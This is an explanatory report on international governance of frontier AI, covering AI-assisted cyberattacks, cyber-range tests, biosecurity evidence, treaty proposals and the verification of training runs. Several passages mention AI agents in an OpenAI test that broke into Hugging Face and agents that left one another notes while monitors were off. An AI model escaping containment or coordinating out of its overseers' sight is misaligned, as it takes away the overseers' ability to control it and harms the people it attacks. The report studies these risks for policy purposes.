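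The FBI warned on 5 December that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks..." (December 2026). A month earlier, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* had predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. The FBI's warning suggests that two years was too long an estimate, at least for attempted attacks. The warning is not evidence of serious damage, though, because such attacks can fail.

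All this evidence supports the fear of misuse, but only some of it supports the fear of a rival state. The NCSC wrote of "threat actors", a term that covers criminals as well as governments. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals. The clearest case involving a state dates from 2025. According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, a Chinese-backed group used AI agents for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in each intrusion, and people stepped in at four to six decision points. The model was Anthropic's Claude, so the group did not have to wait for Chinese laboratories to catch up. Chip controls would not have stopped the group, but better checks on Anthropic's customers might have.

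### How long a lead in cybersecurity lasts

The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn relied partly on cheap open models. The strongest models can do much more. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI, published "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July break-in, never succeeded.

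The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real company would have staff who might notice an intruder, as Hugging Face's did. The extra access was more realistic than the lack of defenders, because criminals often start with stolen passwords. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can find than of how often they would succeed against a defended target. Even so, progress was very fast. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* called for action in the same month as the new results.

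OpenAI predicted in August that many other models, including open ones, would soon be able to do what its agents had done in July. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the lag for open models at six to seven months in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026). That is about twice the three months that Sebastian Raschka found for general ability. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, so if the lag stays the same, around March or April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model about as good at hacking and remove its safeguards.

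If a group of democracies wanted to use those months to protect itself, its hospitals, banks and power companies would have to get the best models, find their own weaknesses and fix them before everyone else had the same tools. But the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait three months for Mythos 5, and by Epoch's estimate that delay used up nearly half the lead before the agency could test anything.

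The benefit would also be hard to keep within the group, because software makers usually send the same fixes to customers everywhere. The head of the NCSC said in November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. A hospital in Shanghai that installs those fixes gains as much as one in Manchester. One bloc's lead in defence can therefore protect almost everyone and gives rivals little reason to resent it, whereas a lead in attack benefits only the side that has it and gives the other a reason to catch up.

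Epoch's estimate of six or seven months may also overstate the lead over some opponents. It covers models that anyone can download, but an attacker who buys resold access to an American model doesn't have to wait for those to catch up. Chinese companies may have better models in house than they release, which would make the lead over Beijing shorter than the lead over ordinary criminals. If those companies stopped releasing their best models, criminals would fall further behind but the Chinese government would not.

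A half-year lead is still useful, because an organisation can install many updates in that time. But a bloc cannot use the same lead both to strengthen its defences and to slow development. If American laboratories took the six-month slowdown Aschenbrenner had in mind, open models would have nearly caught up in cybersecurity before work resumed. A lead also gives no protection against an accident like July's, in which the danger came from one of the leading companies.

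### What the biological evidence can settle

Biological weapons worry people more than cyberattacks do because a vaccine takes much longer to reach everyone than a software update. There is far less evidence about the biological risk, and the best experiment is fairly reassuring. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory ("Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology", February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot of that period could quickly turn an untrained person into a capable laboratory worker.

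A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real effect, especially in a trial of this size. If the participants were split evenly and 10 per cent of those without AI finished the tasks, a doubling to 20 per cent among those with AI would probably not have been significant. The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge might benefit more from a good answer.

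The bigger problem is that the trial tested older models. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the British institute's hardest network and GPT-6 Astra did so every time, so a single new model can make a reassuring result out of date. Nobody has shown a similar jump in biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work, but the trial cannot rule one out for later models. Developers' own judgements are more recent and more cautious. In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which covers existing chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance.

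Repeating the trial with current models would help but take time. Hong and colleagues published their results more than half a year after the models they tested came out, which is about as long as open models now take to catch up in cybersecurity. If the lag in biology is similar, people will be able to download models as good as today's before anyone knows how much such models help with laboratory work.

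## What the proposed international bodies could do and what they could check

Testers need access to models before release to get results sooner than Hong and colleagues did. Testing is one of several jobs that governments have proposed for an international AI body. It could also assess the science, set standards, collect accident reports, check that states and companies keep their promises, call governments together in a crisis, or build AI itself. Some of this work has begun, but no existing international body has the right to enter an AI laboratory.

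### Assessing the science

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals for three years, with at most two from any one country. The United States voted against appointing them. They review existing research in an annual report and in shorter briefs, such as the one on the Hugging Face break-in, but they may not tell governments what to do. Their mandate excludes military AI. They have no right to see a company's records, so they depend on what developers publish or volunteer.

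The panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every UN member, where governments compare their approaches. The co-chairs write a non-binding summary. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

The usual model for a scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line, so they can't easily disown it. This process is slow, and the last full round of reports ran from 2015 to 2023. The AI panel's experts don't need such approval, and they published their brief on the break-in about two months after it happened. The faster process is better for a technology that changes every few months, but it also makes it easier for ministers to ignore an unwelcome finding.

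The United States and China were among the 30 countries that contributed to an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI in May 2024. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the report as evidence that rival states can work towards a common understanding of the risks, but warns that governments might bend such reports to suit national interests.

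### Setting standards

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and the signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Ukraine and the EU. Parties must assess how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge decisions based on AI. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and a conference of the parties then oversees it.

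The convention has large gaps in its coverage of frontier AI. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt their national security activities. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention was not written with escaping agents in mind, but a lawyer might argue that it covers OpenAI's July test under that exception.

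Technical standards are more detailed, and governments and companies fight over them because they can favour one country's products. For example, a World Trade Organization agreement tells countries to use international standards instead of their own. Bucknall and colleagues write that in practice this lets China impose on foreign companies standards that Chinese participants pushed through the UN's telecommunications agency, though they consider such misuse the exception. They also see some common ground on safety, because several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry, much as Western developers signed a set at the Seoul summit in 2024.

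### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on a declaration about the safety of advanced AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as initial signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, as did four research and civil society groups. The declaration stayed open to others, and by the next morning the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer listed Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. France, Britain and Japan had stayed out of the September Call.

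The signatories made three main commitments:

- They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and build a public repository of testing tools and methods.
- Companies will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Governments, for their part, recognise that the law must make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
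- They will share information about serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. Governments will also offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside evaluation could argue that this wording doesn't require it to start. Developers made a firmer promise to put in place ways to stop a model they control, "including during training and internal use". This would have covered the OpenAI agents in July, but someone has to notice a problem before they can shut a model down, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on that test.

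In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian government's version leaves out verification, but this makes little practical difference because the three commitments do not create a body to carry it out.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and also notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. The declaration's main advance on the September Call is that two of the three leading American developers signed specific promises, and journalists, legislators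 and the developers' own employees can now hold them to those promises.

### Testing models

National institutes do most government testing of frontier AI. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and a year later they formed a network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Since December 2025 the network, which Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates, has called itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises, including one on AI agents in July 2025. The Paris signatories want it to make test results easier to compare and more accessible to other countries.

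The members have very unequal resources and powers. Australia gave its institute A$29.9 million for four years, Canada gave its own C$50 million for five, and Japan's has had a staff of about 23. Britain's recent Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and into cyberdefences for public services, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine their makers, while the other institutes mostly test what companies agree to show them.

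The American institute also has a second job that may conflict with testing. When the Trump administration renamed and redirected it in June 2025, the Commerce Department said the institute would guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. If Kenyan or French testers wanted stricter common standards, the network's most important member could therefore oppose them as a matter of policy.

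Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, would like independent experts to check how developers manage risks, perhaps by working inside the laboratories. The American nuclear regulator similarly keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An expert inside an AI laboratory could see a training run go wrong as it happened, which nobody can do by testing a finished model.

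But access is of limited use to the public if the company decides what the expert may publish. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator wrote about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are reasonable, since a full account of a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. An official body could read the unredacted text and tell other governments whether the company removed anything serious.

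### Reporting accidents

Nobody connected OpenAI's agents with the attack on Hugging Face until nine days after the July break-in. A shared alert system might have shortened that delay by giving each company a place to report what it had seen. The Paris signatories want such systems to cover serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The second category matters most because warning signs can appear before any damage occurs. When an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving one another notes in late May, no one outside the company had suffered any damage, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report under a rule limited to accidents.

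The signatories did not create the alert system, though. They agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and what it might cover.

States would first need a common definition of an incident. They would also have to settle who must report to whom, how soon and in how much detail. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases rely on news articles and so miss whatever companies keep to themselves. A central office can be valuable even without the power to punish. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Victims may have become more willing to report attacks or to blame AI for them, but nobody would have seen the change without a single place to report to.

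Companies and governments also need a reason to report incidents honestly. In the United States, pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A neutral office for AI could remove the names from reports and pass on the lessons. Removing names would work for a flaw in a common type of test environment, but less well for an incident that showed how capable a secret model was, because only a few laboratories could have built the model.

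### Calling states together

The September Call asks UN members to consider an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Security Council can already meet on AI. Permanent members cannot veto the decision to meet, because it is procedural, but they can veto substantive decisions that follow.

Deciding who declares that a model has crossed the threshold is harder. If only the developer's government can do so, that government may keep quiet. The World Health Organization handles the same problem by letting its director-general declare an international health emergency even when the affected country objects. The director-general takes advice from an expert committee and can issue recommendations but not orders. A similar official for AI would need independent information about new models, which is another reason to have testers.

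Britain hopes to use the G20, which it chairs in 2027. The group consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted it to agree on common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). On 30 November he gave the planned agreement a name, the "Manchester Compact", and set out four principles:

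- People keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, the institute said AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but stressed that it was highly uncertain about this.

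The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a G20 agreement, unlike the Paris declaration, could cover every leading developer. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries on board. The G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff or power to make law, but it can create lasting bodies. In 2009, during the financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which has no legal powers but reviews how its members carry out agreed rules. A similar board for AI would suit the Manchester Compact and might be tolerable to an American government that rejects a global regulator.

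Britain has decided to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is understandable, since a British law alone would do little to change what happens in California. But it leaves Burnham asking other countries to accept checks that Britain has not yet written into law, and if the talks fail, Britain will still have no AI law of its own.

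### Building AI jointly

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is the favourite template for a joint AI project. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. A similar laboratory for AI could give scientists from many countries a frontier model to study and give its members an AI supplier that no single government controls.

CERN may not do military work and must publish its results. A frontier AI laboratory could not safely publish all of its results, because releasing the parameters of a dangerous model would give everyone access to the model. It would also be harder to fund. At the price per gigawatt that Jensen Huang quoted, a site with 100,000 advanced chips would cost about $7 to 8 billion, several times CERN's annual budget, and would need new chips within a few years. Delay is another risk. ITER, a fusion project whose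 partners include the United States, Russia and China, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private companies may overtake the project.

A joint laboratory would end the race only if national and private projects shut down to make way for it. Otherwise it would be another competitor, probably a slow one. A smaller laboratory for safety research makes more sense because it could study existing models and would not need to win the race.

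### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

The best-known proposal for checking compliance came in 2023, when Sam Altman and two colleagues suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA has about 180 member states. Under its safeguards, countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, install cameras and seals, and check that none has gone missing. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

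*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Both technologies can do great good and great harm, and rival powers compete to lead in each. For inspectors, the most important similarity is that both depend on a scarce physical input. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs a very large number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

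The comparison with nuclear technology fails in several ways. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree much more about how dangerous it is. AI models are also harder to track. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and copying it leaves the original in place. IAEA inspectors know something is wrong when plutonium is missing, but inspectors can't rule out a copy of a model elsewhere by confirming that the original is where it should be.

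Secret nuclear work can also leave traces. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme while they were regularly checking its declared sites. The IAEA then gained wider powers, in countries that accept them, to visit undeclared places and swab surfaces for uranium particles. An AI training run leaves no such residue, so once it ends, an inspector has only electricity bills, computer logs and the memories of the staff.

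The most serious problem is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full IAEA safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily accept inspections at some civilian sites, and the IAEA does not count their warheads. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers in the same way would miss nearly all the frontier laboratories.

American and Soviet disarmament treaties are therefore a better guide. Under the 1987 treaty that scrapped their medium-range missiles, each side kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors could measure, and in some cases look inside, vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no right to move freely through the factory. An AI treaty could copy that limit by letting inspectors monitor the power and data lines of a computing centre without reading the models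 inside.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it fails, because we can learn from policies that would not work for AI. One example is the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal to give an international authority control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. One of the studies in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Amodei's proposal to widen America's lead and negotiate with China from that position has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan.

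### Checking a training run

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run larger than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure. A developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this:

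100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A site with 100,000 AI chips draws 140 megawatts if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. That is roughly as much as 100,000 American homes use. A foreign government can spot a site this large from satellite pictures, power lines and construction permits. An inspector inside could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and read the electricity meter.

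None of that shows what the chips are computing. Training a model and answering customers' questions use the same chips and a similar amount of power. An inspector could tell them apart by monitoring traffic between the chips, because all of them must constantly exchange results to train one large model, whereas small groups can answer questions separately. The developer could also save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. The inspector would then pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training and check that it produces the next copy. Repeating a thousandth of the run would occupy the whole site for about 42 minutes. But the inspector would be handling the model and its training data, which the company and its government most want to keep from foreigners.

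A developer could cheat in several ways. It could claim that its chips ran at 20 per cent of their capacity, so that the same 29 days of training would count as 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the limit. It could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and later continue with another 6 × 10²⁵ under a new name. It could use 10,000 smuggled chips in an ordinary-looking warehouse and wait 289 days. Or it could distil someone else's model, which takes far less computing. Treaty drafters can deal with the first two by defining how to measure a run and by counting all of a model's training towards the limit. The other two require intelligence work and controls on chips.

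The limit also weakens over time, even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months as developers found more efficient methods. If that continues, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth as much computing in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. The table shows how much smaller the inspectors' target becomes if the chips stay the same.

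| Training run | Operations | Chips | Days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, large site | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 29 | 140 MW |
| Today, small site | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 289 | 14 MW |
| Same ability in two years | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 12,500 | 29 | 18 MW |
| Same ability in four years | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,560 | 29 | 2 MW |

So in four years, an equally capable model could come from a site that looks like an ordinary office server room, and its developer would not have to declare it. Better and cheaper chips would shrink the site further. Governments could lower the limit every year, but each cut would bring more universities and small companies with harmless projects under the rules. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though the Commission may change that figure. The large site in the example could finish a training run of that size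 in under three days.

A compute limit is therefore most useful for deciding whom to inspect first. Only tests of a model's abilities can show whether it is dangerous, and they come after most of the training, when someone could already steal the model.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and colleagues proposed a less intrusive system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would set minimum standards and audit each country's AI regulator, leaving the regulator to deal with companies. Countries that passed would agree not to import products that rely on AI from countries that failed, and not to sell them advanced chips.

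Civil aviation works in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. In 2015 it found serious problems with Thailand's supervision, and Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand reformed its regulator, and the agency withdrew its warning in 2017. The pressure to reform came from other countries' decisions about their own airports, so the agency never had to inspect a Thai aircraft or punish anyone.

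*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal that Hatz describes, uses similar incentives. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict what non-members can buy. Hatz notes that clubs of advanced states risk deepening global inequality, a complaint many governments already make about the nuclear regime. This objection applies less to certification if the standards cover only safety, so that a country can pass whatever its form of government, and if poorer states get help meeting them.

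### One model under three systems

Suppose governments agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can take over a well-defended computer network without human help. A company in California then finishes training such a model and plans to use it internally for several months before selling it.

Under a network of institutes, the company decides whether to let anyone test the model. If it agrees, American and British testers could confirm the result within weeks and advise the company to tighten its security, but they could not order it to. The EU's AI Office could demand changes before the company sold the model in Europe but would have little power over internal use. China, which is outside the network, might learn of the model from news reports.

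Under certification, auditors check whether American law requires the company to report its result, and whether a regulator has the staff to verify it and the power to stop the work. No foreigner has access to the model. The United States would probably fail under the federal rules of late 2026, because the White House accord is voluntary and its auditors report to the company's own board. Other members would then have to stop buying American AI. They would be unlikely to do so, because they would be cutting themselves off from it, as Washington did to them in June. The same sanction would work well against a small country that hosted a careless laboratory.

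An inspectorate would have known about the training run in advance from the company's declaration. Its staff could watch the test, make sure the model had no route to the internet and report to the agency's board, which would call governments together within days. Of the three systems, only this one would give Beijing reliable information about an American model and Washington reliable information about a Chinese one. It also carries the greatest risk of spying. If the company shut the inspectors out, the board could appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

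The three could divide the work. Inspections are worth their cost and intrusion at perhaps a few dozen very large computing sites, mostly in the United States and China. Certification suits the many countries that have some AI industry but no frontier laboratory. Both would need testers with the skills the institutes are now developing, so funding the institutes is a sensible first step even for a government that doubts inspections or certification will happen.

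### What rivals could safely research together

Nobody has yet shown that the methods for checking a training run work well enough for a treaty, and neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a method the other developed. Bucknall and colleagues therefore asked which kinds of safety research the two countries could do together. They considered four dangers of joint work: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw.

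They judged two areas to be relatively safe. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Research on verification usually concerns how to confirm a claim, such as how much computing a run used, and need not improve any model. Shared infrastructure is riskier, because a tool or computer built for safety research can also serve other purposes. Joint evaluations are also riskier, especially tests for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers, which can involve national security secrets. This complicates Amodei's plan to begin with a narrow agreement on biological weapons, which may be the easiest subject for governments to agree on but among the hardest for their scientists to test together.

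Even verification research has risks. Engineers who design a monitoring device may need to know a lot about the other side's chips, and an inspector who counts the chips may notice how the building's security works. A dishonest partner could also build into the device a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution.

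The paper presents the judgements of 22 researchers, most of them at Western universities and think tanks, and contains no experiment. They do not claim to have found the best areas for cooperation. It is also much easier for governments to let scientists study inspection than to admit inspectors. But joint research has helped to bring a stalled treaty into force before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and then argued for years about how to measure an explosion from abroad. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a blast at its test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The treaty came into force two years later. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar with AI. Each side would run a training job of a size known only to itself, and the other would try to measure it.

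## Whether security language helps or hinders cooperation

American and Chinese engineers can try such an experiment only if their governments let them, and that may depend on how leaders talk about AI. Jean-Noël Barrot, Dario Amodei and others took the subject to the Security Council in the hope that fear of a common danger would persuade rivals to cooperate. Critics expect security language to make cooperation harder, because officials who treat a technology as a matter of national security tend to keep secrets, hurry their own projects and work only with allies.

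During the Cold War, security fears led to both cooperation and competition. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct line to keep a misunderstanding from starting a nuclear war. In 1960, John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the claim that the Soviet Union was gaining a lead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had at most a couple of dozen, but the United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles. The governments and the weapons were the same in both cases, but in 1963 the leaders feared a war that neither could control, while in 1960 Kennedy feared being overtaken.

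### Racing and restraint as a game

A simple game shows why those two fears have different effects. Two states each decide whether to race on AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because racing takes more effort and neither pulls ahead. A state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

Suppose first that AI poses no common danger. If its rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

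The example can also include a danger that hurts both states regardless of who causes it, such as an AI model that escapes its developer. This danger lowers each state's payoff by 1.5 when one state races and by 2 when both do.

| State A | State B | Payoffs without common danger (A, B) | Payoffs with common danger (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 4, 0 | 2.5, −1.5 |
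| Restrains | Races | 0, 4 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, because 3 is more than 2.5. But racing is still the best reply to racing, because 0 is better than −1.5. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each state wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. If State A thinks that State B will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect:

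from restraint: 3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) = 4.5*p* − 1.5

from racing: 2.5*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2.5*p*

Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.75, so even a government that fully accepts the danger will race unless it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If two governments fear AI but lack that confidence, both race and get 0, which is worse than the 2 they would get if AI were harmless. They then need assurance, meaning evidence that the other side is holding back, more than another warning.

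More alarm would also help if both governments felt it. Doubling both losses would lower to one third the confidence each needs in the other's restraint. But alarm in only one government does not help. A government that thinks the danger is a hoax is still in the original game, where racing is always the better choice. Its rival can predict this and has to race too, however worried it is. Donald Trump used the word "hoax" in September, which gave any Chinese official who fears AI a reason to doubt that the United States would match Chinese restraint.

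Alarm about the rival makes restraint harder. If officials come to believe that the payoff from being left behind is 2 lower than in the table, they need to be 87.5 per cent sure that the other side will hold back. If they value winning alone at 3.5, which is 1 more than in the table, racing is again the better choice whatever the other side does, despite the common danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could let one country dominate the rest. This would make winning more valuable and losing worse, so his view that a treaty is fanciful is consistent with that claim.

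Inspections have the opposite effect. If State A could discover early that State B was racing, it could cut its loss from 1.5 to 0.5. It would then need to be only 50 per cent sure that State B would hold back. Inspections could therefore make restraint a sensible choice even if they missed some cheating.

The game is much simpler than the real contest. Companies make many of the decisions, and "restraint" could mean anything from reporting accidents to halting a training run. Governments also choose more than once, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other later for defecting. But each has to be able to see what the other did, so they still need verification.

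### How precautions alarm other states

In a security dilemma, one state's effort to protect itself makes others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell one another's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software for its staff to repair would find the same flaws for an intruder, and a foreign government looking at satellite images of a data centre can't tell which use its owner intends.

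Chip controls have already set off a small spiral of this kind, in which each side could describe every step it took as defensive. Washington restricted exports to protect its military lead. Beijing saw this as containment and put more effort into making its own chips, while Chinese companies copied American models. American security agencies then treated the copying as a new threat.

The dilemma also arises between allies. The June order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's best models was supposed to make Americans safer. In response, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of a need to "build out and diversify" and said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies.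 *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) says that G7 members are directing hundreds of billions of dollars towards technological independence from the United States while also trying to cooperate with it.

A government can sometimes reassure others by making a sacrifice it would avoid if it meant harm. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. Soviet leaders had often made speeches about peace, but a government planning an invasion would hardly have given up the soldiers and tanks it needed. In AI, a government could promptly tell its rival about an embarrassing accident in one of its laboratories. The notification channel that Scott Bessent proposed to China in September could carry such a report, if Beijing agrees to it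 and both sides use it to report more than attacks on themselves.

### Race talk and safety standards

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way. Such talk could hinder debate about other ways of developing the technology, and it could start a real race, in which developers would cut corners on safety. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

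Their warning came four years before ChatGPT. Companies and governments now compete openly, so people who speak of a race are partly describing what is happening. That makes it harder to tell how much such talk adds to the competition. An American laboratory would probably hurry to beat its American competitors even if no politician ever mentioned China.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a more specific charge about risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their model for setting thresholds is the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found formal risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept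 in everyday life. He thought engineers should estimate the dangers, and elected bodies and the public should decide how much danger to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups have taken over the decision about when AI is safe enough to use in weapons and critical infrastructure. They say both cite a supposed arms race with China and "speculative" fears of human extinction to justify using AI there before it meets the usual standards. They expect this to weaken the United States, because unreliable systems give an enemy more to exploit.

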